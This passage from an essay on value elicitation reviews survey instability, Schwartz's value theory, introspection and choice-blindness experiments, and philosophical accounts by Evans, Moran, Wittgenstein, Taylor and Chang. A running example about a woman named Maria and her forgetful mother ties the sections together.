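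On their theory, people hold reasons for favouring each side of an issue. A question brings some of these reasons to mind, especially recently considered ones, and the answer is roughly the average of the reasons recalled. So the teacher may have held both views throughout. In a 1987 survey, Zaller and Feldman asked people what had gone through their minds as they answered questions on jobs, public services and aid to black Americans. Depending on the issue, between 36% and 48% showed some sign of being torn between the two sides. That rose to about three quarters when interviewers got people to talk about both sides before answering.

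Zaller and Feldman conclude that most opinions have "both a central tendency and a variance". Unlike Converse, they think the reasons behind people's answers are real, and unlike Achen, they don't think there is a single true answer behind them. They predicted that thinking beforehand would bring more reasons to mind and make answers steadier, but among people who followed politics least, answers given a month apart were less consistent. On job guarantees, the correlation was 0.45 for those who had stopped to think and 0.68 for those who had not. The comparison is imperfect because the ordinary version of the survey made it easier for people without an opinion to drop out.

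*The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019) found a better way to separate the explanations. Earlier tests had compared people by their general political knowledge, while this one compared them by whether they knew which party or candidate stood further to the left on the issue itself. If bad questions caused most of the instability, this knowledge should have mattered little once the researchers averaged several answers. In six comparisons from American and British panels, each averaging answers to four economic questions, the average correlation over time was 0.82 among people who placed the parties or candidates correctly on all four and 0.34 among those who got none right.

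They write a person's measured opinion as the true opinion plus three kinds of noise:

measured opinion = true opinion + u + v + pw

Here u is error from the question, v is variation in which reasons come to mind, and w is extra noise that applies only when the person can't place the parties correctly (p is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise). Averaging reduces all three.

For the least informed fifth of one American sample, the correlation over four years was 0.22 for single economic questions and 0.52 for averages of 25. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts about 0.88 for the averages if the questions were interchangeable measures of one fixed opinion. Questions about different policies are never quite interchangeable, and the best-informed fifth also fell short, reaching 0.86 instead of 0.96. But the shortfall was much larger among the least informed, many of whom seem to have had only a weak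 underlying leaning.

Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on a typical policy issue. Even people who knew the parties' positions often changed their answers if they disagreed with their own party. Some of the stable answers may therefore reflect loyalty to a party, although people also choose a party because they agree with it. But on abortion and a few other familiar issues, answers were fairly stable even among people who didn't know where the parties stood. On these issues, a person can easily see what she cares about without knowing much about policy.

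### Changing an answer within minutes

*Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) suggests that some instability would remain even with excellent questions and well-informed people. In most of its 53 surveys, people chose between two options, such as invented political candidates, answered a few similar questions, and then answered the original question again. On average, 23% changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected if they had tossed a coin each time. Better wording made little difference. Neither did prompting people to think about the same topic before they answered each time, which counts against Zaller and Feldman's explanation, at least for choices like these.

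Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in how people turn beliefs into choices. In one test, they told people that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and asked how they would vote for four separate offices. Always choosing A gives the best chance of being right each time, but 45% of people were less consistent. Some of them may have spread their votes deliberately to reduce risk. The invented candidates in the other surveys may also have seemed about equally good, in which case people lost nothing by switching between them.

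Still, a person who switches answers 23% of the time can lean strongly towards one of them. Someone who chooses an option with probability p, independently each time, changes her answer between two askings with probability 2p(1 − p), which is about 23% when p is 0.87.

### Schwartz's circle of values

All this evidence concerns policies and candidates. Values should be steadier if people use them as standards across many situations. Shalom Schwartz's theory is the most widely tested account of those standards. His ten basic values are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence is concern for the people close to you, and universalism extends that concern to everyone and to nature.

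The theory arranges these values in a circle, with values close together when the same action can serve both. Benevolence is next to universalism because helping people often serves both. It is roughly opposite power and achievement because getting ahead may require putting one's own interests first. Self-direction and stimulation are opposite security, conformity and tradition. If the circle is right, people who give one value unusual priority will tend to give more priority to its neighbours and less to its opposites. Schwartz and others have found roughly this pattern in samples from dozens of countries.

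Schwartz built two main questionnaires. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate items such as "equality" as guiding principles in their lives, on a scale from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which is less abstract, they read short descriptions of people with particular goals and mark how much each person is like them. Researchers usually subtract a respondent's average rating from each of her scores to measure how important each value is to her relative to the others. This partly corrects for people who rate everything highly, like the patients who gave both long life and comfort ten out of ten.

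### Following the same people for years

In a study published in 2016, Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley followed almost 4,000 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years. Another study published that year, by Michele Vecchione and colleagues, followed 270 young Italians for eight years. In both studies, some average ratings changed, but people largely kept their places relative to one another. For example, those who cared more than others about tradition mostly still did at the end.

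Each score contains error, so the raw correlation between two occasions understates how stable the underlying value is. If scores with a reliability of 0.7 correlate at 0.56, the estimated correlation for the value itself is 0.56 / 0.7, or 0.8. The correlation can be high even if everyone changes, as long as they all change by the same amount.

Value scores also change when people's lives change. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues questioned Ingrian Finns before and after they moved from Russia to Finland. After the move, the migrants gave more importance to security and universalism and less to power and achievement. This is consistent with the existence claim, which doesn't require a person to keep a value for life. A change that follows an upheaval is also quite different from the random answering Converse described.

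Value scores correlate with some behaviour, which suggests that they record more than how people like to fill in forms. In a sharing game that Schwartz ran with Israeli students, cooperation correlated at roughly 0.4 with the priority they gave to benevolence and at roughly −0.4 with the priority they gave to power. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for about a sixth of the differences between people in how much they cooperated, which is respectable for a questionnaire. Anat Bardi and Schwartz found in 2003 that the connection between values and everyday behaviour was strong for stimulation and tradition but weak for benevolence, security, conformity and achievement. They suggested that people behave kindly because of social norms, whatever their own priorities.

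Twin studies offer another check. The usual estimate of the share of variation due to genes is twice the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins, so correlations of 0.4 and 0.2 would give 40%. Studies of value scores generally find a moderate genetic contribution and a smaller one from growing up in the same home. The estimate assumes that identical twins' upbringings are no more similar than fraternal twins' in ways that affect their values. Even if that assumption is wrong, an interviewer cannot have created a resemblance between twins who answered separately.

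These scores clearly reflect something stable, but it need not be a value in the full sense. A cheerful, sociable person may like the word "helpful" all her life without using helpfulness as a standard. Her score would be stable, partly heritable and mildly related to her behaviour. To show that she holds the value, researchers would also need evidence that she criticises herself when she falls short of it, or gives something up for it.

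### Values that people have never had to defend

In "Values as Truisms" (1998), Gregory Maio and James Olson tested how much thought lies behind such ratings. By a truism they meant a belief that we never learn to defend because nearly everyone around us shares it. Earlier research on persuasion had used the example of the benefit of brushing one's teeth. Maio and Olson suspected that values such as equality and helpfulness are also truisms. When they asked students to analyse their reasons for holding these values, the students' ratings changed. Asking for reasons did not have this effect when the experimenters first gave students arguments for the values.

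The result counts directly against the neutrality claim, because an apparently harmless request changed the answer. It is weaker evidence against the existence claim, since the students may have cared about equality for years and changed their rating because the few reasons they could find were a poor sample of why they cared. People may also invent reasons unrelated to why they care, which is a problem for the access claim. But if a few minutes' reflection can move a rating from six to five, the number cannot have been a precise fact about the person. A rating that stays the same for years may still be imprecise, because people who never examine a value have little reason to change how they rate it.

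### What Maria's score can't tell her

Suppose Maria fills in Schwartz's questionnaire every year for eight years, and benevolence always ranks near the top. We would have good reason to believe that she cared about the people close to her before any of our three interviewers arrived. But she couldn't use the score to decide what to say to her mother, since honesty and kindness both count towards it.

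Adding more questions would make the score more reliable but wouldn't solve this problem. Averaging discards whatever is peculiar to one question, and much about Maria's case is peculiar. The listener is her mother, the news is a death, and her mother will have forgotten it by teatime. If single questions have a reliability of 0.3, the average of ten has a reliability of 0.81. That average correlates at only √(0.81 × 0.3), or 0.49, with the answer to an eleventh question of the same kind, so it accounts for about a quarter of the differences in people's answers to it. We should expect it to account for less when the question is as unusual as Maria's.

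The existence claim therefore holds up well for broad priorities and for issues that people know and care about. It fails for many policy questions, on which much of the public has at most a weak leaning. Determinacy holds in a looser form. Maria's values could make her much more likely to comfort her mother than to correct her, even if she sometimes does the opposite, and an interviewer could discover that tendency by returning often enough. But if she chooses truth about half the time and comfort the other half, averaging her answers will only measure the conflict more precisely.

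## Can people tell what they value by looking inward?

Researchers who use a questionnaire like Schwartz's infer Maria's values from the pattern in her answers. Outside research, we usually just ask someone what she cares about and believe her unless we suspect she is lying.

Philosophers call the presumption behind this practice first-person authority. Under this presumption, a person's sincere statement about her own mind counts as true unless there is good reason to doubt it. If Maria says she is worried about her mother, it would be odd to ask for her evidence, but her sister would need evidence, such as Maria's tone of voice, to say the same about her. Maria was also present every time she lied or told the truth, including the times nobody found out. The presumption allows for mistakes, as when a man says he isn't jealous while reading his wife's messages. But the access claim requires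 people to be right about their values most of the time.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) is the best-known challenge to people's authority about their own minds. Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When interviewers asked whether position had affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it, often with a worried glance at the interviewer.

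In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and half saw him being cold, and those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms more irritating. They insisted that these traits had made them dislike him, but their dislike had made them judge the traits more harshly.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their own judgements by working out what would plausibly cause them, as an outsider would, rather than by observing what did. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having students read about a woman applying for a job as a counsellor, with details varied at random, such as whether she had spilled coffee. The students judged her on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected their judgements. Other people, given only a rough description of the details, guessed the effects.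 Their guesses correlated with the students' reports at between 0.77 and 0.99. Both groups were almost perfectly accurate about what affected judgements of the applicant's intelligence. For how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, the students' reports correlated with the real effects at only −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders were no more or less accurate.

These results are about why people judge as they do, whereas the access claim is about what they value. Nisbett and Wilson allow that a person knows more than observers do about her own "emotions, evaluations, and plans". That covers much of what Maria might say about herself, but "I value honesty above comfort" is partly a claim about what moves her judgements, since values are standards for judging options. She could be wrong about that in the way the students were wrong about the coffee. If everyone she knows believes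 that good daughters are honest, she may report honesty as her reason because it seems plausible.

### What the critics dispute

Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. Their studies therefore show that people can misidentify causes, but not how often they do.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the experimenters had asked participants for something they could not have known. Each student saw only one version of the teacher, so self-examination could not reveal the effect of his warmth, which appears only in a comparison of the two groups. Ben Newell and David Shanks raised a different problem with the stockings experiment in 2014. A shopper might look at the pairs from left to right, find no difference and choose the last one she handled. Position would then have affected her choice only by setting the order in which she looked,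 and "these seemed at least as good" would accurately describe her thinking. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that a habit of shopping around might explain the effect.

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that the accuracy of people's reports depends on when and how they are asked. People can report their thoughts fairly accurately while they work on a problem. If someone asks them later why they did something, they may no longer remember the relevant thoughts and so infer an answer. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, treats this exchange as typical of how polarised the argument over introspection had become. But the two positions are compatible on the point that matters for elicitation. Maria's account of what she was thinking as her mother asked for her husband deserves more trust than her explanation, a month later,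 of why she answered as she did.

### A survey that reverses its own answers

For decades, researchers lacked a good way to show when people were giving false reasons for their choices. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) observed that the 1977 article was among the most cited in consciousness studies, but that no experimental programme was continuing its work. They let people choose between two photographs of faces, secretly handed them the one they had rejected, and asked why they had picked it. Many people didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

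In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) applied the method to moral opinions. They asked people walking through a park to fill in a survey on a clipboard, and 160 people aged 17 to 69 agreed. Of these, 81 rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible. The other 79 rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. Each person rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree).

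Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When the volunteer folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, uncovering versions of the statements with the opposite meaning. "Forbidden" had become "permitted", for example, while the volunteer's mark stayed where it was. The experimenter then asked the volunteer to read out and explain three answers from that page, two of which now meant the opposite of what the volunteer had intended. To prevent misunderstanding, the experimenter also restated the position ("so you do agree that ...?").

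People corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues. These figures are on the high side because they include cases in which someone said nothing at the time but claimed after the explanation to have felt that something was off. Overall, 69% of the volunteers missed at least one of their two reversals. The missed reversals moved answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, so the original answers were not lukewarm. People with more extreme answers were more likely to notice, but they still missed about a third of the reversals when their answers were at the very ends of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing than anyone else.

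Some people might have misread one altered word and gone on defending their original view. To check, the researchers gave transcripts of the explanations to three raters who didn't know which answers had been altered. The raters' estimates of each speaker's position correlated strongly with the reversed answers (0.71). Counting only cases where all three raters agreed, 53% of the volunteers argued for the opposite of their original opinion at least once.

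If Maria could see her values by looking inward, a sheet with the wrong answer on it should look wrong to her. Hall and colleagues make a similar argument against the theory that moral judgements rest on gut feelings, since the reversed statements should then have felt wrong. But a mark in one's own handwriting is good evidence of what one thinks, and people rarely have reason to suspect their own questionnaires. In the experiment, whatever inner access people have conflicts with this forged evidence, and they accept the forgery about half the time.

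Hall and colleagues also consider whether opinions are real if people allow them to be reversed. They are reluctant to conclude that they aren't, because then half of Swedes would have no view on the most prominent current moral issues. That implication is unwelcome, but it isn't evidence against the conclusion. Converse drew similar conclusions about American voters.

### A week later

The 2012 volunteers learned about the trick straight away, so nobody could tell whether their new opinions would have lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week before revealing theirs. Their participants, mostly students in Lund, used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 political statements from 0 to 100. The software then displayed four of the answers, two of which it had moved to the other side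 of the midpoint. Half the participants only read each answer aloud, and the other half also gave reasons for it. Everyone rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

| | Experiment 1 (140 people) | Experiment 2 (232 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversals that people accepted | 52% | 50% |
| Accepted reversals: opinion on the new side minutes later | 73% | 67% |
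| Accepted reversals: opinion on the new side a week later | 41% | 47% |
| Untouched answers: opinion on the other side minutes later | 11% | 13% |
| Untouched answers: opinion on the other side a week later | 12% | 17% |

The figures for accepted reversals exaggerate the effect of the trick, because people decided for themselves which reversals to accept. In the first experiment, their average confidence had been 56 out of 100 in the answers whose reversal they accepted, and 70 in the answers they corrected. Less certain opinions would probably have moved more anyway. It is fairer to compare all the reversed answers, corrected or not, with all the untouched ones, because the software chose at random which answers to reverse. On that comparison, the trick had a real but modest effect. It moved opinions by 12 or 13 points within minutes, and after a week by about 5 points in the first experiment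 and 7 in the second.

Strandberg and colleagues also conclude that arguing for the false answer increases the shift in people's answers. Among people who accepted a reversal, giving reasons added about 10 points. But people who had to give reasons corrected more reversals, so those who still accepted them may have been unusually unsure. Across all the reversed answers, giving reasons added only about 3 points, which was not statistically significant in either experiment. People who talked longer about an accepted reversal also did not shift further.

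Results outside the laboratory vary. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered voters' answers on issues that divided the left from the right, and the voters detected no more than 22% of the changes (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* found that reversing people's answers in Argentina did not change their voting intentions.

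### Julie, Mark and the missing reasons

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed another way people can fail to understand their own morality. With Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy, he told 31 students at the University of Virginia a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer challenged every reason the students gave for condemning this. If a student mentioned birth defects, the interviewer pointed to the contraception. Approval rose from 20% to 32%, but most students still condemned the siblings, and some admitted that they couldn't explain why. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. In his view, a flash of revulsion produces the judgement and people look for reasons afterwards.

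Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had reasons that the interviewer had talked them out of mentioning. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story was, from 0 to 100. These students found it believable that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that nobody would suffer (20).

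Next they repeated the interview with 28 other students, 21 of whom condemned the siblings. All 19 who heard the interviewer argue that the siblings' act was harmless still condemned them, but most withdrew reasons they had given earlier. At some point, 15 students said they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. But all 21 believed that the siblings or people close to them would come to harm. The interviewer pointed out the contradiction to 17 of them, who agreed that they had been wrong to withdraw their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there had been no harm.

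In a third study, Royzman and colleagues counted a person as dumbfounded only if she condemned the siblings while believing both that they had done no harm and that harmless acts are never wrong. Of 53 students, 14 held both beliefs, and four of those had condemned the siblings. After interviews, one of the four would neither defend his verdict nor give it up.

The rate of one in 53 is not decisive, because most of the 53 could not have met the definition of dumbfounding, and the four who could are too few to show how common it is among such people. Royzman and colleagues also acknowledge that some students may have inferred the harm from their feeling that the act was wrong. These students' belief in the harm would then be sincere but would not have caused their judgement, much like the students' complaints about the teacher's accent.

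Either way, a dumbfounded student knows that she condemns incest and lacks only a justification. Maria could likewise be certain that she must not correct her mother but be unable to say why. The second study is more worrying for researchers because those students knew their answer and withheld it to suit the interviewer.

### Looking at the matter instead of the mind

The philosopher Gareth Evans argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that people know what they think by considering the world. His account differs from the picture all these experiments suggest, in which an inner eye sees a value well or badly. If asked whether I believe there will be a third world war, I don't search my mind for a belief. I think about armies and alliances, just as I would if asked whether there will be such a war. Philosophers call this transparency, because a person looks through the question about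 her mind to the question about the world.

Transparency explains why Maria can speak with authority without observing anything inside herself. To say whether she thinks her mother should hear the truth, she thinks about her mother. Transparency also fits Nisbett and Wilson's results quite well. A shopper can learn which pair of stockings she thinks is best by considering the stockings, but she can't learn what led her to think so that way.

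The method has two limits when applied to values. First, it gives only Maria's view at the moment of asking. Thinking about her mother may bring back a view she already had or produce a new one, and the two can feel alike. Second, values differ from beliefs. Once I conclude that a war is likely, I believe it. But a man can conclude that courage is worth upholding and never hold himself to it, so his conclusion isn't enough to make courage one of his values.

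Richard Moran takes transparency further in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). He considers someone in psychoanalysis who accepts on her analyst's evidence that she believes another person has betrayed her, although she finds no betrayal when she thinks about what that person did. She can report this belief as she might report somebody else's, but she can't avow it. An avowal, in Moran's sense, informs the listener, but it also expresses the speaker's own verdict on the matter and commits her to it. If Maria says "I value honesty" in this way, she accepts that others may criticise her when she lies. Her authority comes from being the one who has to make up her mind, and it doesn't require her to be especially good at observing her mind.

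This account explains why we treat a lie from Maria as a lapse and not just as proof that her questionnaire was wrong. By avowing honesty, Maria adopts it as a standard, but she may not follow it afterwards, just as a smoker who sincerely resolves to quit may still be smoking a year later.

Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that people are reliable even about their present experience. In "The Unreliability of Naive Introspection" (2008), he describes his wife remarking that he seems angry about the dishes. He examines himself and sincerely denies it, but she may well be right, because she can see his face. Many people also believe that they see most of a scene sharply, until they try to identify a playing card held well off to one side. These errors concern experience, so they don't directly show that people misjudge their values. But Schwitzgebel argues elsewhere that an attitude is a whole pattern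 of reactions. Someone may sincerely assert that all races are equally intelligent and still be surprised whenever a black student says something clever. What people sincerely say is one part of that pattern, and they may have trouble noticing the rest.

### Wittgenstein's diary

Someone who trusts introspection might reply that Maria's value is a private inner state, and that nobody else can say she has misdescribed it. The private language argument in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) challenges ideas of this kind. Wittgenstein imagines a man who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation. The sensation has no outward signs, and he gives "S" its meaning by concentrating on the feeling.

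1. A private language is one whose words refer to things that only the speaker can know, so that nobody else could understand it.
2. A word has a meaning only if there is a difference between using it correctly and using it incorrectly.
3. That difference requires that a use can seem right to the speaker without being right.
4. The diarist has nothing to check a new "S" against except his impression that this sensation is the same as the first one.
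5. That impression is the very thing that needs checking, so it cannot serve as the check.
6. For the diarist, therefore, whatever seems right is right, and "S" has no meaning.
7. The same holds for every word in a private language, so no such language is possible.

Most of the objections are to the fourth and fifth premises. A. J. Ayer replied in 1954 that all checking has to stop somewhere. A traveller who checks a train time against the timetable still has to trust that he recognises the figures. Ayer saw no reason why recognition should be good enough for the traveller but not for the diarist. Defenders answer that another passenger could correct the traveller, whereas nobody could ever correct the diarist.

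Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to facts so private that nobody else can know them. Maria's honesty differs from the sensation "S" because she learned the word "honesty" from other people, and the value shows in what she says to her mother, what she criticises in her sister and what she feels guilty about. The argument is compatible with the value being hers alone and with her knowing it better than anyone else. It also doesn't show that she had no value before the interview or that her community decides what she values. But it does undermine the claim that "honesty" names an inner feeling of hers that no conduct could ever count against. If she claimed that, she could no longer distinguish being right about her value from merely seeming right.

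### Misreported, absent or settled by answering

Suppose Maria tells an interviewer that her mother should hear the truth, but that isn't how she felt the day before. She may have cared most for years about comforting her mother, and said "truth" because it sounded more respectable, which is a misreport. She may have had no view, and could just as easily say "comfort" next month. Or she may have formed her view by answering, and kept it since. Only the misreport is purely a failure of access. In the other two cases the existence claim fails because she had no view to report, and in the last the neutrality claim also fails because answering gave her one.

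Accepting a reversed answer is compatible with all three, as an experiment in *Self-delivered misinformation* shows. People watched a short film and answered questions about it, and the researchers secretly altered some of the answers. Where people missed the change, 68% of their later answers followed the altered version, while they changed only 19% of the answers the researchers had left alone. Most of them had presumably taken in what happened in the film. So people can adopt a false record, defend it and repeat it later even when there was a right answer to remember.

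The untouched answers in Strandberg's experiments help to test whether people who accepted a reversal had no opinion. The software picked the statements to reverse at random, so people must have been willing to accept a reversal of about half of the untouched answers too. If all of those answers came from people with no opinion who picked a side at random, half of them should have changed sides within a week. That would be about 25% of all untouched answers, even if the rest never changed. The real figures were 12% and 17%. Some people may have remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which would hide some random answering. Unless memory explains the low figures, a good share of the people who accepted a reversal must have had at least a leaning beforehand. In the Argentine experiment, people were also less confident about reversed answers even when they hadn't noticed the reversal.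 This could be a trace of the original opinion, although people are also more likely to miss the reversal of an answer they were already unsure of.

It is harder to show that answering settled a value. The new opinion would have to last and to affect the person's other judgements and actions. Strandberg and colleagues showed that some of the change lasts for a week, but they measured it with the same statements, so a false memory of the first answer could explain it. The unchanged voting intentions in Argentina suggest that a new answer may not affect much else. Maio and Olson's study of truisms does not show that answering settled a value either, because it measured only ratings.

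Asking people whether their view is new doesn't help much. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. Students who felt they had chosen to do so moved towards the view they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. So Maria might sincerely say that she has always believed in telling her mother the truth, even if she first came to believe it during the interview. To find out, an interviewer would need evidence from before the interview, such as an old letter from Maria to her sister about what to tell their mother.

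## Does putting a value into words discover it or make it?

Suppose Maria's old letter turns up, and its only line on the subject is "I couldn't bear to see her watching the door." An interviewer asks why she couldn't bear it. After a long pause Maria says, "Because nobody should have to wait alone for someone who isn't coming", and adds that she has always felt this. The letter doesn't state that principle, but the principle seems to explain what she wrote. On the retrieval view she has found a value she already had, and on the construction view she has just made one. Charles Taylor thought both descriptions were incomplete.

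### Strong evaluation

In "What Is Human Agency?" (1977), Taylor distinguished two ways of judging one's own desires. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, illustrates them with a man at the beach. When he picks vanilla ice cream over strawberry because he feels like it, he evaluates weakly, and he makes no mistake if he feels like strawberry tomorrow. When he sees a child drowning, he judges that saving her is worth more than finishing his ice cream, and he wants to be someone who would want to save her. This is strong evaluation, which means judging desires, actions or whole ways of living as higher or lower, noble or base, profound or superficial. Taylor later added that these distinctions are valid independently of our desires and choices, and that we use them to judge both.

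When a person evaluates strongly, she applies a value, in the sense of a standard for judging options. A simple way to tell a value from a preference is to consider how she would feel about losing it. A man might not mind losing his taste for vanilla, but he would be alarmed at what he had become if he found that he no longer cared whether people drowned. So we might ask Maria whether she would mind losing her regard for honesty if her life became easier. We would learn more from her answer than from a rating out of ten, although she would still be predicting her own reaction and could be wrong.

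"Interpretation and the Sciences of Man" (1971) gives another of Taylor's reasons for distrusting ratings. In Taylor's account, political scientists treated a person's values as facts they could establish by recording whether he agreed with a statement. But the researchers chose the wording, relying on their own understanding of what people cared about. They could show that people who agreed with certain statements were more active in politics. That correlation holds whatever the statements mean to those people, so it cannot show that the researchers understood them. Schwartz's circle of values is a partial answer, because the same pattern would be unlikely to appear in dozens of countries if people read the items in completely different ways. But the pattern doesn't show whether Maria would have used any of the words on the form.

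### Being wrong about something one changes

In the same essay, Taylor rejects two simple accounts of how words relate to feelings. The first is that words label feelings that would be there anyway. Taylor objects that someone who learns a richer vocabulary of emotion, perhaps from a good novel, often comes to have a richer emotional life, and that nobody can neatly separate noticing more from feeling differently. The second is that "thinking makes it so". He objects that people cannot talk themselves into just any description, and that some of the descriptions they gladly adopt are self-deception.

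Taylor's *Self-interpreting animals*, collected in 1985, makes the general claim that human beings' understanding of themselves is part of what they are. For example, a man who is ashamed of his accent sees it as something that lowers him. If he decides that he has merely absorbed other people's snobbery, he may still blush when he speaks, but he no longer feels quite the same shame.

Applied to values, the argument has six steps.

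1. What a person values consists partly in how she understands it, including what she thinks is at stake and why it is worth upholding.
2. Before she has words for it, this understanding is vague but not empty. It shows in what she admires, refuses to do and feels guilty about.
3. Finding words changes the understanding, because words bring contrasts she had not drawn before.
4. Finding words therefore changes the value, at least slightly (from 1 and 3).
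5. Some wordings conflict with her earlier guilt, admiration and refusals, even if she would like to accept them.
6. The wording is therefore answerable to something it did not create (from 2 and 5).

A description can be accurate even if it changes what it describes, so steps 4 and 6 are consistent. The sentence has to make sense of Maria's earlier reactions, and it helps shape the more definite value she has afterwards. Moran, in *The Image of Self-Knowledge*, describes a simpler case, in which someone cannot solve a problem because he has been taking a false assumption for granted. When he notices the assumption, he drops it, but "I was assuming that" is still a true report of what he believed.

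Maria's sentence is harder to check because it is in the present tense. She says that she cares, and accepting the sentence may help make it true. Her agreement now is therefore weak evidence, and most of the test has to come from her earlier reactions, which may fit several sentences. The line in the letter would also fit the less flattering "I can't stand feeling helpless". But the two explanations predict different reactions elsewhere. If helplessness was the trouble, Maria should have felt better as soon as she left the building. If it was the waiting, she should have kept worrying at home, and seeing a stranger left waiting in the same corridor should have bothered her too. An explanation deserves more trust if it also accounts for reactions nobody had in mind when she offered it.

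Steps 1 and 5 are open to serious doubt. A critic of step 1 can say that a person's value is just a disposition to feel and act in certain ways, and that her understanding of it is separate, though it sometimes influences the disposition. A weaker form of step 4 would survive, because words could still change the disposition, so asking would still not be neutral. The experiments on choice blindness count against step 5, because people in them tolerated wrong descriptions so readily that they often defended the opposite of their own opinions. But in Strandberg's experiments the reversals had only a small effect a week later, and they concerned survey statements, which most people had never had to live by. The evidence suggests that a person's earlier reactions constrain what she will say about herself, though often too weakly to stop her from defending a wrong description at the time.

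Taylor has since said that the process has no natural end. In an interview with Nigel DeSouza (2018), he contrasts moral ideals with statements like "The metre reads 5.3", which leave nothing to clarify. He says many of our ideals "only get properly defined through expression", which includes conduct as well as speech. Socrates' remark that the unexamined life isn't worth living would tell us little without the dialogues in which he examines people. By the same reasoning, the evening when Maria talked about her father as if he might walk in is part of what defines her value, and a rule she later drew from that evening might capture the value only partly. This makes the articulation view awkward for anyone running a survey, who needs an answer by a certain date, because even a faithful answer can later be superseded by a better one.

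### Changing a value and making one

"Construction" can be causal or constitutive. In causal construction, asking changes a value the person already has. In constitutive construction, she has no value on the matter until she states one, and stating it is part of what makes it hers.

Asking someone about a value can change it and still measure it correctly. A cold thermometer cools a thimbleful of warm water, but it correctly shows the temperature the water ends up with. If the thermometer starts at 20°C, has the same heat capacity as the water and settles at 30°C, the water must have started at 40°C. Nobody can do this calculation for an interview, but researchers could question a randomly chosen half of a group about honesty and then observe how everyone behaves. The difference between the two halves would show how much the questions changed people's conduct on average, but not how much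 they changed any particular person's.

Constitutive construction is more like making a promise. Before Maria promises her sister to visit on Sundays, there is no promise for anyone to detect, and no correction could recover one. Victoria McGeer takes a related view of people's authority over their own minds. A person has what McGeer calls "maker's knowledge" of her attitudes, because she helps to determine what they are. (Moran's account of avowal as making up one's mind belongs to the same family.)

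Under either kind of construction, some answers are still better than others. A thermometer can be broken, and a promise can be insincere, rash or incompatible with an earlier one. If Maria never visits, her sister may fairly say that she didn't mean the promise. Taylor argues in *The Ethics of Authenticity* (1991) that choosing something is not enough to make it matter. In his example, a person can't just decide that the most significant thing in life is wiggling his toes in warm mud. He would need to explain what made it significant, perhaps that mud was sacred, and the explanation would appeal to something besides his decision.

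"What Is Human Agency?" makes a similar point about Jean-Paul Sartre's student, a young man in occupied France torn between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French. Sartre concluded that no doctrine could settle the question and the student simply had to choose. Taylor replied that the student is torn only because his mother and his country both already have a claim on him. If his choice created these claims, he could end the dilemma by declaring one of them void. This is a good argument against the idea that people create all their values by choosing. But a person could still create some of her values, as long as she has others she did not choose.

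A person's behavior before the interview can help distinguish the two kinds of construction. If Maria had been comforting her mother on nine evenings out of ten, and did so every time after the interview, the interview probably strengthened a leaning she already had. If she had gone back and forth for months and then settled, she more plausibly made up her mind while answering. In practice the two will often be mixed, because a long-standing leaning can be definite about some evenings but not others.

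### Ruth Chang on hard choices

Maria values both honesty and kindness, and even a perfect description of each would not settle how to weigh them. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggests that when we judge something best "all things considered", we rely on a more comprehensive value that includes the competing values as parts and determines how much each counts. For Maria it might be something like being a good daughter to a mother who cannot remember. We often have no name for such a value. The suggestion explains why some trade-offs are easy. Sparing her mother an hour of terror plainly matters more than correcting her about which day the gardener comes, although we could not work that out from honesty or kindness alone.

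Okapal (2010) argues that none of Chang's arguments for comprehensive values succeeds. On rival theories, the circumstances, a purpose or a principle can determine how much each value weighs. Maria would then have no larger value to find, and would need to look harder at the situation or adopt a principle. Chang's account fits some people's experience of struggling to find the right description of a role, but that struggle doesn't prove that a single value lies behind it.

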